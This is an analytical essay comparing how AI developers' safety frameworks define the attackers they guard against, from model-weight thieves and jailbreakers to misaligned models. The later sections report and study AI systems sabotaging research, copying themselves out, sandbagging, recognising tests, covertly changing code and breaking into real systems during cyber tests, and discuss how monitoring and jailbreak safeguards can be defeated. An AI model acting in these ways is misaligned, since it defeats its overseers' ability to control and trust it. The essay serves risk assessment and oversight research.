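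The effect of a theft depends on what the thief does with the model. A foreign intelligence service or a rival company would usually want to keep it to itself, so few would-be terrorists would use it. Anthropic's premise is stronger for these thieves than for an employee who wants to sell the weights widely or believes they should be public. Anthropic itself wrote in the ASL-3 report that stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" its weapons scenarios require.

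Anthropic did not publish the number of employees who could steal the weights. A small number is reassuring if the worry is that one of them will turn criminal, but less so if an outside hacker can take over an employee's account, because one such account may be enough. Organized criminals were still in scope after the change, and hijacking an employee's access is one of their ordinary methods.

Anthropic's controls reduce this problem, even though Anthropic no longer promises this in its standard. Anyone who wants access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which gives security staff more time to notice a theft. A one-terabyte file takes less than three hours to copy at 100 megabytes per second, but more than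 eleven days at one megabyte per second. In May 2025, these limits were preliminary, and Anthropic expected to make them low enough only over time.

The weakest premise is that theft is irrelevant to automated AI research. A stolen model that could do a junior researcher's work would help the thief build better models, perhaps with fewer safeguards. For this reason, Google recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and RAND's SL3 is the level meant to stop insiders. The comparison isn't exact, because Google's threshold is probably higher than the one Anthropic was discussing, and Anthropic had a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration. Still, the danger of sabotage by the model is no reason to ignore the danger of theft.

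### The objection about timing

Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. Critics objected that a company should not lower a security standard just before it has to meet it. Some suspected that Anthropic could not meet the old one.

In reply, Anthropic can point to the changelog, where it bases the change on the threat and not on its own readiness. It published the change before activating the standard, and it adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 only as a precaution. Reading a rule more carefully just before it takes effect is also not suspicious, because people often notice then that it requires the wrong thing.

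No public evidence shows that Anthropic failed to meet the old standard. But it had revised the same policy on March 31, six weeks earlier, and had left most insiders in scope. It cited no evidence from those six weeks that insiders had become less dangerous. The timing doesn't refute Anthropic's reasons, but it makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic set the bound based on the threat or on how hard it was to defend against. This would have been clearer if Anthropic had stated in the changelog how many people had access and what protecting against them would have required.

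### Who counts as an insider

The new footnote covers more people than many readers had thought. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a LessWrong post, Habryka pointed out that Anthropic runs its models in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, but Habryka argued that if an executive at one of these companies approved stealing them, that company's spies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.

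Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to its cloud environments without exceptions. Another Anthropic employee said the May 14 change had put the scenario out of scope, and that people with authorized access at a partner company could count as insiders. Habryka had understood "insider" to mean the perhaps 50 to 100 Anthropic staff with the relevant access, and estimated that the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access, but could not explain why the footnote referred to access to *systems that process* weights instead of to the weights themselves.

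Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The employee doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable. The disagreement about wording matters more than the estimate, because a company can't test its security against a list of attackers if its own staff and informed outsiders disagree about who is on it.

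Contractors' access was a larger gap. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a Next Web article that draws on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, reports that roughly 50,000 people working for outside vendors had access to models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of suspicious exchanges. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even "CB-1 threat actors," which probably means attackers with basic technical training. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have found work with one of its vendors.

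In May 2025, Anthropic had argued that many people would find it easier to get access without safeguards through a jailbreak than through theft. These contractors needed neither, because Anthropic had given them that access for their jobs.

### Attackers beyond one company's reach

In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced the detailed requirements for future levels with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make. For automated AI research, Anthropic asks the whole industry in the current version to calibrate its security to the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime." Companies and states that belong to such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

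To apply the rule, a developer lists the plausible attackers, removes those bound by a credible safety regime, and prepares for the strongest that remain. No such regime exists yet, so the strongest are the intelligence services of the leading cyber powers. If those powers agreed on enforceable safety rules, the strongest remaining attacker might be a smaller state or a crime syndicate, and less security would be enough.

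The idea is sensible, since one reason to fear theft is that the thief might use the model carelessly. But it makes the required security depend on politics, which can change quickly. If a state left the regime, a company that had secured its data centers against weaker attackers might need years to strengthen them. "Plausible" and "credible" also have no stated test, so much depends on who applies them.

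The recommendation's security level also doesn't match the attacker it assumes. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not make even users "backed by top-tier states" much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4. But RAND designed SL4 for a leading state's standard operations, and stealing a model that could automate AI research would probably be a top priority for such a state. Without a safety regime, SL5 would be the matching level.

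RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic cited this judgment when explaining why it could no longer promise on its own to meet the highest standards. A state can recruit a company's employees, tamper with its hardware before delivery and use flaws nobody else knows about. The company can't vet staff with a government's intelligence files or inspect every factory in its supply chain. Nevo therefore proposes a national effort to reach SL5. American nuclear regulation also leaves defense against enemy states to the government. The military has at least a general duty to defend nuclear plants, but nobody has clearly taken on a corresponding duty for model weights.

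Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals against which the company grades itself, is making it easier to judge how far one company can get. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that networks isolated from the internet would be feasible within one or two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments to measure how much this isolation would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less work on the matching physical security.

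Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to make a broad improvement in security by July 1, 2027, which would complete only "a strong majority" of a list of upgrades. The model that most needs protection from states could therefore exist before this improvement is complete, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the improvement would stop one of the most capable states.

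### The attacker who never steals the weights

Most people who try to misuse a model will open an account and look for a jailbreak, not try to steal the weights. Frameworks describe this attacker less precisely than they describe the thief, and no scale like RAND's matches the attacker's budget and working hours to levels of protection.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard from 2025 required tests showing that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic deliberately didn't specify a number of hours, level of access or pass mark, reasoning that the right standard depends on how quickly it can detect and fix a jailbreak, since a weakness that lasts a day is less useful to an attacker than one that lasts a month.

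Anthropic concentrates on *universal* jailbreaks and worries most about those that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field. This fits its assumption that an attacker needs help repeatedly. The safeguards aren't intended to keep every commonly available fact secret. Anthropic also worries less about jailbreaks that make the model noticeably less capable, because the model is then less useful to the attacker.

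In 2025, Anthropic found that experts needed considerable effort to discover a universal jailbreak. This difficulty helps against an attacker who has to find one alone, because a biology graduate is unlikely to also be an expert in defeating classifiers. It helps less if someone else finds the jailbreak and shares or sells it, so Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks that work against its models.

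### Stand-ins for the jailbreaker

Developers can't recruit real attackers, so they pay other people to act as attackers. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find and report a weakness. Anthropic's bounty gives invited participants a set of test questions related to its weapons scenarios and pays those who get past the classifiers with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic ran an early version on Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the security platform HackerOne before using the new classifiers on Opus 4. Participants and other testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic identified fixes for them.

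A bounty measures how expensive a jailbreak is to find. If a participant expects to succeed with probability p and the reward is R, the attempt is worth making when pR is greater than the cost of their time. An unclaimed bounty is therefore evidence that jailbreaks usually cost more than R to find, but it is little evidence about what an attacker willing to spend ten times as much could do. Bounties also attract only people willing to report what they find, some of whom may value the reputation more than the money.

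Government testers can stand in for stronger attackers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving the American and British governments' AI testing bodies direct access to the scores from the company's classifiers. The testers could see how close each attempt came to succeeding and use that to improve the next one, which an ordinary user can't do. A safeguard that withstands these testers has some margin against attackers who can't see the scores.

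The newest stand-in for a real attacker is an AI system. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system, which attacks safeguards to find their weaknesses, and compared it with the participants in bounties it had run from April 20 to September 11. Both attacked the classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons. Across 24 combinations of eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, the system did better than the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

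Anthropic met its goal of beating its bounty participants before the January 1, 2027 deadline. Its engineers can now test a new classifier within two days, fix the flaws they find and test again, instead of waiting for people to sign up and submit attempts.

The result does not show that the system can beat all human attackers. The 24 combinations share eight questions, so they are not independent tests, and the human attackers were people working for a reward. Anthropic promised a longer account but did not disclose in its announcement how much information the system had about the classifiers. If it had inside information, an outsider's system might do much worse.

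If it had none, the result also changes the assumed attacker. The ASL-3 safeguards relied partly on the effort experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. A criminal with a comparable system could replace much of that effort with a day or two of computing. Anthropic should probably assume a more capable jailbreaker than it did in 2025, even if that person has no special training.

### The attackers developers have seen

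Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides real cases to compare with these assumptions. It describes operations by suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. These are the most notable cases Anthropic disrupted, so they don't show what a typical attacker is like, and they exclude everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

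One case involved a Russian espionage group, which Anthropic's evidence links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It used Claude to research targets, build phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and sort stolen data. When security software detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the code until the software no longer recognized it. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

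Frameworks usually treat state attackers as potential thieves of model weights, and mostly put them out of scope at the current thresholds. This group used the ordinary product. Against attackers who do that, a company's monitoring and account bans may matter sooner than its data center security. A framework that leaves states out of its theft standard can't assume they are also out of scope as users.

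Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters show how few people an attack now needs. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The second attacker also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

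That conclusion raises a problem for any framework that sorts attackers by type. Anthropic's 2025 standard put criminal groups in scope but excluded about ten non-state groups with abilities close to a state's. If AI gives many more groups such abilities, the same exclusion could cover hundreds of groups with no change to its wording. A standard based on the operation, as RAND's is, would at least make the change visible.

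The criminals also relied heavily on other people's access. One used an AI key stolen from a victim to attack more organizations for about three weeks, so vetting the account holder would not have helped. In another case, attackers used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. None of these cases involved stealing an AI model's weights, but a similar attack on an AI developer could give an outsider covered by the 2025 standard the same access as an insider the standard did not cover.

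## When the AI system itself is the assumed threat

The criminals in Anthropic's cases needed stolen keys and tokens to get inside a company. A misaligned model would already be inside, so most of the characteristics frameworks use to describe a human attacker don't apply to it.

RAND's scale is hard to apply to a misaligned model because the model has no fixed budget. It runs on its developer's computers and can use whatever the company makes available, including copies of itself.

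The threat also changes with each training run. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Unlike a nuclear power company, which can't retrain the terrorists it guards against, an AI developer can try to train a model that doesn't attack when it could.

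Testing is harder, though, when the AI itself is the assumed threat. A nuclear plant tests its defenses against mock attackers who try to win. When a developer tests a model for misalignment, the model is itself the possible attacker and may behave differently if it recognizes the test. Anthropic won't guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard for this threat, because AI may "increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing."

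### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do if it tries. Propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation, including when nobody has asked for it. In a misuse case, a person supplies the intention and the model only the skill, but a misaligned model would supply both. If a is the chance that a model attempts serious sabotage in a given year, s the chance that the attempt succeeds, and H the harm, the expected harm is

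a × s × H

Limited capability keeps s small, and good alignment keeps a small. A developer that could be certain of either would not need the other.

No number of clean tests can prove that a model will never attack, although a single successful attack proves that it can. If a model misbehaves in a share q of the relevant situations, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − q)^n. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, so 300 clean results make a rate above 1% unlikely. They provide little evidence against a rate of one in 10,000, yet a model with that rate would misbehave about 100 times a year if it faced a million such situations annually. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't tell the tests from real use.

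OpenAI has found large differences between models in their propensity to misbehave. It gave them some of its hardest hacking exercises to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, when tested without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, although it is the stronger hacker. Because OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra's result is better evidence about that kind of misbehavior than about others.

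In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabeled transcripts to influence later events. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior the company had seen over the previous six months. Individual cases like these show that a tendency exists, but not how common it is.

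### How the frameworks word the threat

Anthropic's row on "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, supposing that something directed it toward that goal. Whether it has any such tendency doesn't matter at this stage. Because the threshold depends on use as well as capability, the same model could cross it at one company but not at another that gives it less access.

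A model's inclinations matter when the developer argues that sabotage won't happen. While the danger is only plausible, Anthropic accepts an argument based mainly on what the model can't do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects some combination of restricted access, monitoring, capability tests and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive or sabotage.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic tied its case about misalignment to a threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 gives misalignment a separate row, so the requirement can apply earlier, to a model that has a lot of access but can't yet automate research.

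Google moved in the other direction in April 2026, when version 3.1 put AI research and misalignment in a single domain. A model reaches the lower, tracked level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control." The critical levels in this domain depend only on AI research, so a model that was very good at evading oversight but mediocre at research would not need a safety case. The two abilities probably rise together, so this gap may never matter, but Google doesn't give that as a reason for the design.

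Google also gives propensity more weight than Anthropic does. At the tracked level, it can accept the risk solely because it judges a model very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm. Its checks apply to outside release and "high-risk" internal use but not to further development. Google doesn't specify whether running a dangerous test counts as high-risk use.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), autonomous replication and undermining safeguards among its research categories, a secondary list that also includes nuclear weapons. Together, these four nearly describe a dangerous misaligned model. The framework addressed misalignment mainly through safeguards for models with other dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed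 this because the previous version had only one sentence on the subject. It also called some of the proposed methods for assessing these safeguards poor, and objected that OpenAI could rely on an unspecified selection of those methods.

For Astra, OpenAI added unauthorized actions by the model to misuse as a pathway to severe cyber harm, and considered this pathway in internal development as well as release. It now wants a very high standard of alignment, with rapid detection and containment as a second layer. But Astra's skill at hacking triggered these changes, and the tendencies on the 2025 research list still have no thresholds of their own.

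| Framework | What triggers stronger safeguards | How propensity counts | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Capability, reliance and access | One of several kinds of evidence | Mostly use inside AI companies for now |
| Google, tracked level | Situational awareness and stealth | Can be enough by itself | Release and high-risk internal use |
| Google, critical levels | Accelerating or automating AI research | One consideration among several | Release and high-risk internal use |
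| OpenAI, for Astra | Critical cyber capability | The first layer of protection | Development and release |

All of these triggers depend on capability. This is more cautious than basing them on propensity, since a model's tendencies can change with the next training run. Propensity matters afterward, as a reason to believe that a capable model is safe enough to use.

### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

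Anthropic set out that kind of reasoning at length in its second Risk Report. According to The Next Web, the company published it on August 14, 2026, and it covers the period up to July 15. The strongest models it assesses are Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2. The threat is a model that uses its access within an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of serious harm later. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) called this "sabotage."

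The newsletter thezvi reproduces the report's definition of misalignment, which applies to a single computation rather than a whole model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's public statement of how Claude should behave). The threat model is narrower because it excludes careless code and honest mistakes.

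Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general, or undermine particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt training data to help later models. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

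The total risk has three parts: naturally arising misalignment that does harm through these pathways, naturally arising misalignment that does harm in some other way, and misalignment that somebody creates on purpose. Anthropic splits the first part by type of misalignment and calculates each type's contribution as

P × H × U

where P is the probability that it occurs, H the expected harm if it does, and U the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The report doesn't put numbers on these terms. It supports them with eight claims:

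1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic has seen models misbehave, but it thinks they were trying to complete their tasks and that nothing they did was catastrophic.
3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and *pervasive*, appearing across a broad range of inputs, is very unlikely. Anthropic has not seen it in earlier models with similar training.
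4. Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is also low, though Anthropic is less confident of this.
5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, because a model would have to try repeatedly and one detected attempt could be enough to expose it.
6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment, if it existed.
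7. The threat modeling is sufficient, so the eight pathways can stand for the whole of the naturally arising risk.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because creating it unnoticed would be difficult and few people would have a reason to.

From these claims, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The earlier rating was "very low," although the summary of the Mythos 5 system card originally gave it as "low." Anthropic corrected the summary to match the body of the document on June 25, seven weeks before "low" became the official rating.

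Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, argued that the total risk could hardly be very low because Claim 8 already rates one part of it as low. This seems right, since a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz also knew of no strict definition separating the ratings and leaned toward "medium." Without one, readers can tell from the change which way Anthropic's confidence moved but not how far.

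### The premise that carries the most weight

Claim 1 supports much of the rest of the argument. Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment, and it treats this as evidence that there is little of it. That inference works only if models can't hide severe misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that several other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities.

A mistaken premise about covert capability would do large damage because it enters the calculation twice. In an invented example, Anthropic starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is severely misaligned, and its checks would reveal this 95% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability falls to about 0.6%. If the same oversight would later stop 95% of the harm, the remaining risk is about 0.03% of the harm that a misaligned model would do unopposed. But if covert capability cuts both figures to 50%, clean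 checks lower the suspicion only to about 5%, and half the harm gets through. The risk is then about 2.6%, nearly a hundred times higher. The same problem occurred at Fukushima, where one wave flooded both the generators and the electrical panels.

Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that current models perform badly in tests of covert behavior, including reasoning that leaves no trace in what they write. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert abilities might also recognize a test. The simulations by Lynch and colleagues show that models sometimes act covertly, but the researchers detected this in those cases, which fits Anthropic's claim that the ability is still weak.

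A well-documented case of a model deliberately causing serious harm while everything it wrote looked innocent would overturn Claim 1. A sudden jump in ability from one model to the next, which Anthropic itself raises as a possibility, might also overturn it. The argument covers only the models that existed in July, so the question has to be reconsidered for each stronger model.

Even if Claim 1 is true, the company must also look in the right place, because a model's actions can go unnoticed without any covert ability on its part. Anthropic found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during cyber tests only when it went back through about 141,000 transcripts, and it missed a fourth because its search had left out some of the relevant records.

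In October 2025, Anthropic judged the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 to be very low, relying on two general points that it didn't consider sufficient even together. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, which is a claim about propensity, and that the model lacked the capability to reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. The capability point should get weaker as models improve. Such judgments would then depend more on evidence about propensity, which is the kind that a covert model could most easily distort.

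### Whether a list of pathways is enough

Claim 7 has a different weakness. If there is a ninth pathway, the first six claims could all be true and the total would still be too low. Anthropic supports the claim largely by saying that its staff thought carefully about how catastrophe could come about and found these possibilities. That method is poorly suited to an agent that solves problems in ways its developers didn't expect.

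Mowshowitz compares the eight pathways to test data in machine learning, where a good score means little if the developer built the system with the test questions in mind. Anthropic designed its defenses around the pathways, so its success against them is weak evidence about anything else. Mowshowitz adds that most of the pathways require deliberate wrongdoing, whereas the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was mostly incidental.

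Anthropic can reply that some defenses don't depend on the pathway. A model without access to a system can't damage it directly, whatever its plan, and a model that can't manage long, complex operations will fail at most schemes that need them, including ones nobody has imagined. Anthropic recommends internal compartments and restrictions on what models can do, and Google's safeguards include limits on a model's access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, begins with containing models in sandboxes during research. The NRC used similar logic after Fukushima when it required plants to be able to restore cooling whatever the cause of its loss.

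This is a good reply, but it works only if the limits hold in practice. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models in the three incidents Anthropic first disclosed reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Limits on capability also stop holding as models improve, and limits on access make models less useful. Anthropic's threshold concerns systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, so restricting access enough to remove the danger would also remove much of the reason for using them.

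Deciding which access is dangerous also requires another list. But a list of the systems a model can reach should be easier to complete than a list of everything it might do, because the company's engineers can inspect its networks and permissions, and outsiders can check their work. Claim 7 would be easier to defend if Anthropic based it on the list of reachable systems.

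## What evidence justifies the chosen bound

Engineers can inspect a list of the systems a model can reach, but most other parts of a bounding case are harder to check. They concern how many people would attempt an attack, how much a model would help them and how much damage they would do. For these questions, developers rely on expert judgment, tests, trials with volunteers, numerical models and structured arguments. Most of the public evidence is about biology.

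### Expert threat modeling

In threat modeling, experts trace the steps an attacker could take from intention to catastrophe and judge which ones would stop most people. This may be the only evidence available for an event that has never happened. Experts can show that a route exists, or that it fails at some step, but they have little evidence for estimating how many people would complete it.

Biologists disagree most about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench rather than from a text. If this is the main barrier, a model that only gives advice adds little. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that the experts it surveyed generally considered tacit knowledge important, but that some thought its role as a barrier was overstated. Brent and McKelvey (2025) also argue that it is overstated, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological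 Weapons Risk*. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier could create a false sense of security. The case shows that a determined person can get past the barrier, but not how many others tried and failed.

At least one study has directly tested this kind of expert judgment. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, who predicted the result of a laboratory trial with novices. They expected 12% of the novices to succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The trial's designers were even further off, having assumed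 18.8% and 40.4% when they planned it. These experts underestimated how hard the work was and overestimated how much the models would help, though one trial can't show that experts always overestimate AI.

### Capability tests

In a capability test, a model answers questions or performs tasks without a human user. These tests are cheap, and developers can repeat them for every new model. For some of them, Anthropic sets two limits. It considers the dangerous ability ruled out if the score is below the lower limit and present if the score is above the upper one. A score in between calls for more evidence. For two long virology tasks, the lower limit was 50% and the upper limit was 80%. Opus 4 had five attempts at each task and scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.

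Developers often take the limit from the performance of human experts, which models now exceed on many tests. Experts average 22.1% on a virology test that several companies share, and all the Claude models in Anthropic's comparison had already passed that score. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic concluded that the test was saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to help tell safe models from dangerous ones. It did not conclude that its models were as dangerous as expert virologists.

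A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, provided the evaluators elicited its best performance. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the test leaves out the physical work of developing a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly concludes that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, mostly because the tests are so uninformative, and that the risk remains plausible.

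### Uplift trials

Uplift trials are expensive, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had published one by July 2025.

In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. The control group averaged 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, 2.53 times as much. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%. All participants made critical errors.

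Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but close enough that Anthropic did not rule out the danger. This was wise, because Anthropic gives an uncertainty of 13 percentage points for each average, and a control average of 22.5% instead of 25% would have put the ratio at exactly 2.8. No model could have reached the upper limit in this trial, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the control group. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means the difference between the two groups' scores.

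Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether people could carry out work in a real laboratory, not just plan it. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

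Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55% succeeded), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to substantial help.

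Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Many participants were not skilled at getting good answers from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find.

The models have also improved. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND. On one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had prepared correctly but only 12 had succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that only 29 had made preparations that could have worked, so up to 41% of them succeeded. Models had frequently given wrong advice at this stage,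 including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

Amazon ran a much larger planning trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only public tools, another used an unreleased model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revised ones.

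Only the radiological plans met that standard. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones. A model can evidently give good instruction without improving people's plans much more than the internet would. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and no result exceeded the limits in repeat tests.

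| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Groups of 8 to 10 | Weapons plan in up to two days | Basic internet | 63% and 25% average score |
| Laboratory work (2026) | 153 novices | Eight weeks of bench work | Internet, AI blocked | 5.2% and 6.6% finished the core tasks |
| Computer-based biology (2026) | Novices | Questions and coding problems | Internet | Over 17% and about 5% correct |
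| Planning, Amazon's model (2026) | 527 non-experts | Attack plans in four domains | Internet search | Material uplift in one domain |

The computer-based trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. This figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from 5% to 17%, or about three and a half times. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), says uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work, which is consistent with the gap between this trial and the laboratory one. It also reports that two early trials by OpenAI and RAND found no significant uplift even in planning.

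### How the baseline changes the result

All four trials compare people who have AI with people who have the internet. Anthropic chose this baseline because the internet was the most easily accessible alternative to a model. That description was fair when most people searched the web without AI. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search results to keep AI out of their control group, so their baseline was already somewhat artificial in 2025.

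In Anthropic's own trial, the result depended heavily on the comparison group. Opus 4 users scored 2.53 times as high as people with the internet, but only 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released the same day. Both comparisons use the same plans and grades. The first ratio is relevant to whether AI has made the world more dangerous, and the second to how much danger one more model adds. A developer that wanted a low number could choose the second and still report it accurately.

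Ratios also don't show the starting success rate. Going from 1% to 3% triples the rate and going from 40% to 80% only doubles it, but the second increase lets far more attackers succeed. The baseline also depends on people's own skills. A novice may not recognize a wrong answer, while an expert in a neighboring field may need only one missing piece of knowledge.

Amazon's trial has a less obvious baseline problem. The researchers compared each revised plan with the same person's plan from the day before, but no group revised without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day's work. They partly protect against this by also requiring uplift in new plans.

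### Putting numbers on the risk

Trials measure only one part of the risk, which a quantitative risk model combines with the number of attempts and the harm from each success. In an invented example, two groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Each group has a 0.5% chance of success without AI and a 1.5% chance with it. Expected deaths are 100 a year without AI and 300 with it, so AI adds 200.

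| Change to the example | Deaths that AI adds each year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 20 attempts a year instead of 2 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 deaths per success instead of 10,000 | 2,000 |
| AI raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1 | 20 |

Because the model multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in any one of them causes a tenfold error in the answer. If the number of attempts and the deaths per success could each be ten times higher or lower, the answer could be anywhere from 2 to 20,000 added deaths. High values also affect the expected number of deaths more than low ones do. If there is a 90% chance of two attempts a year and a 10% chance of 20, the expected number of added deaths is 380, almost twice the original estimate.

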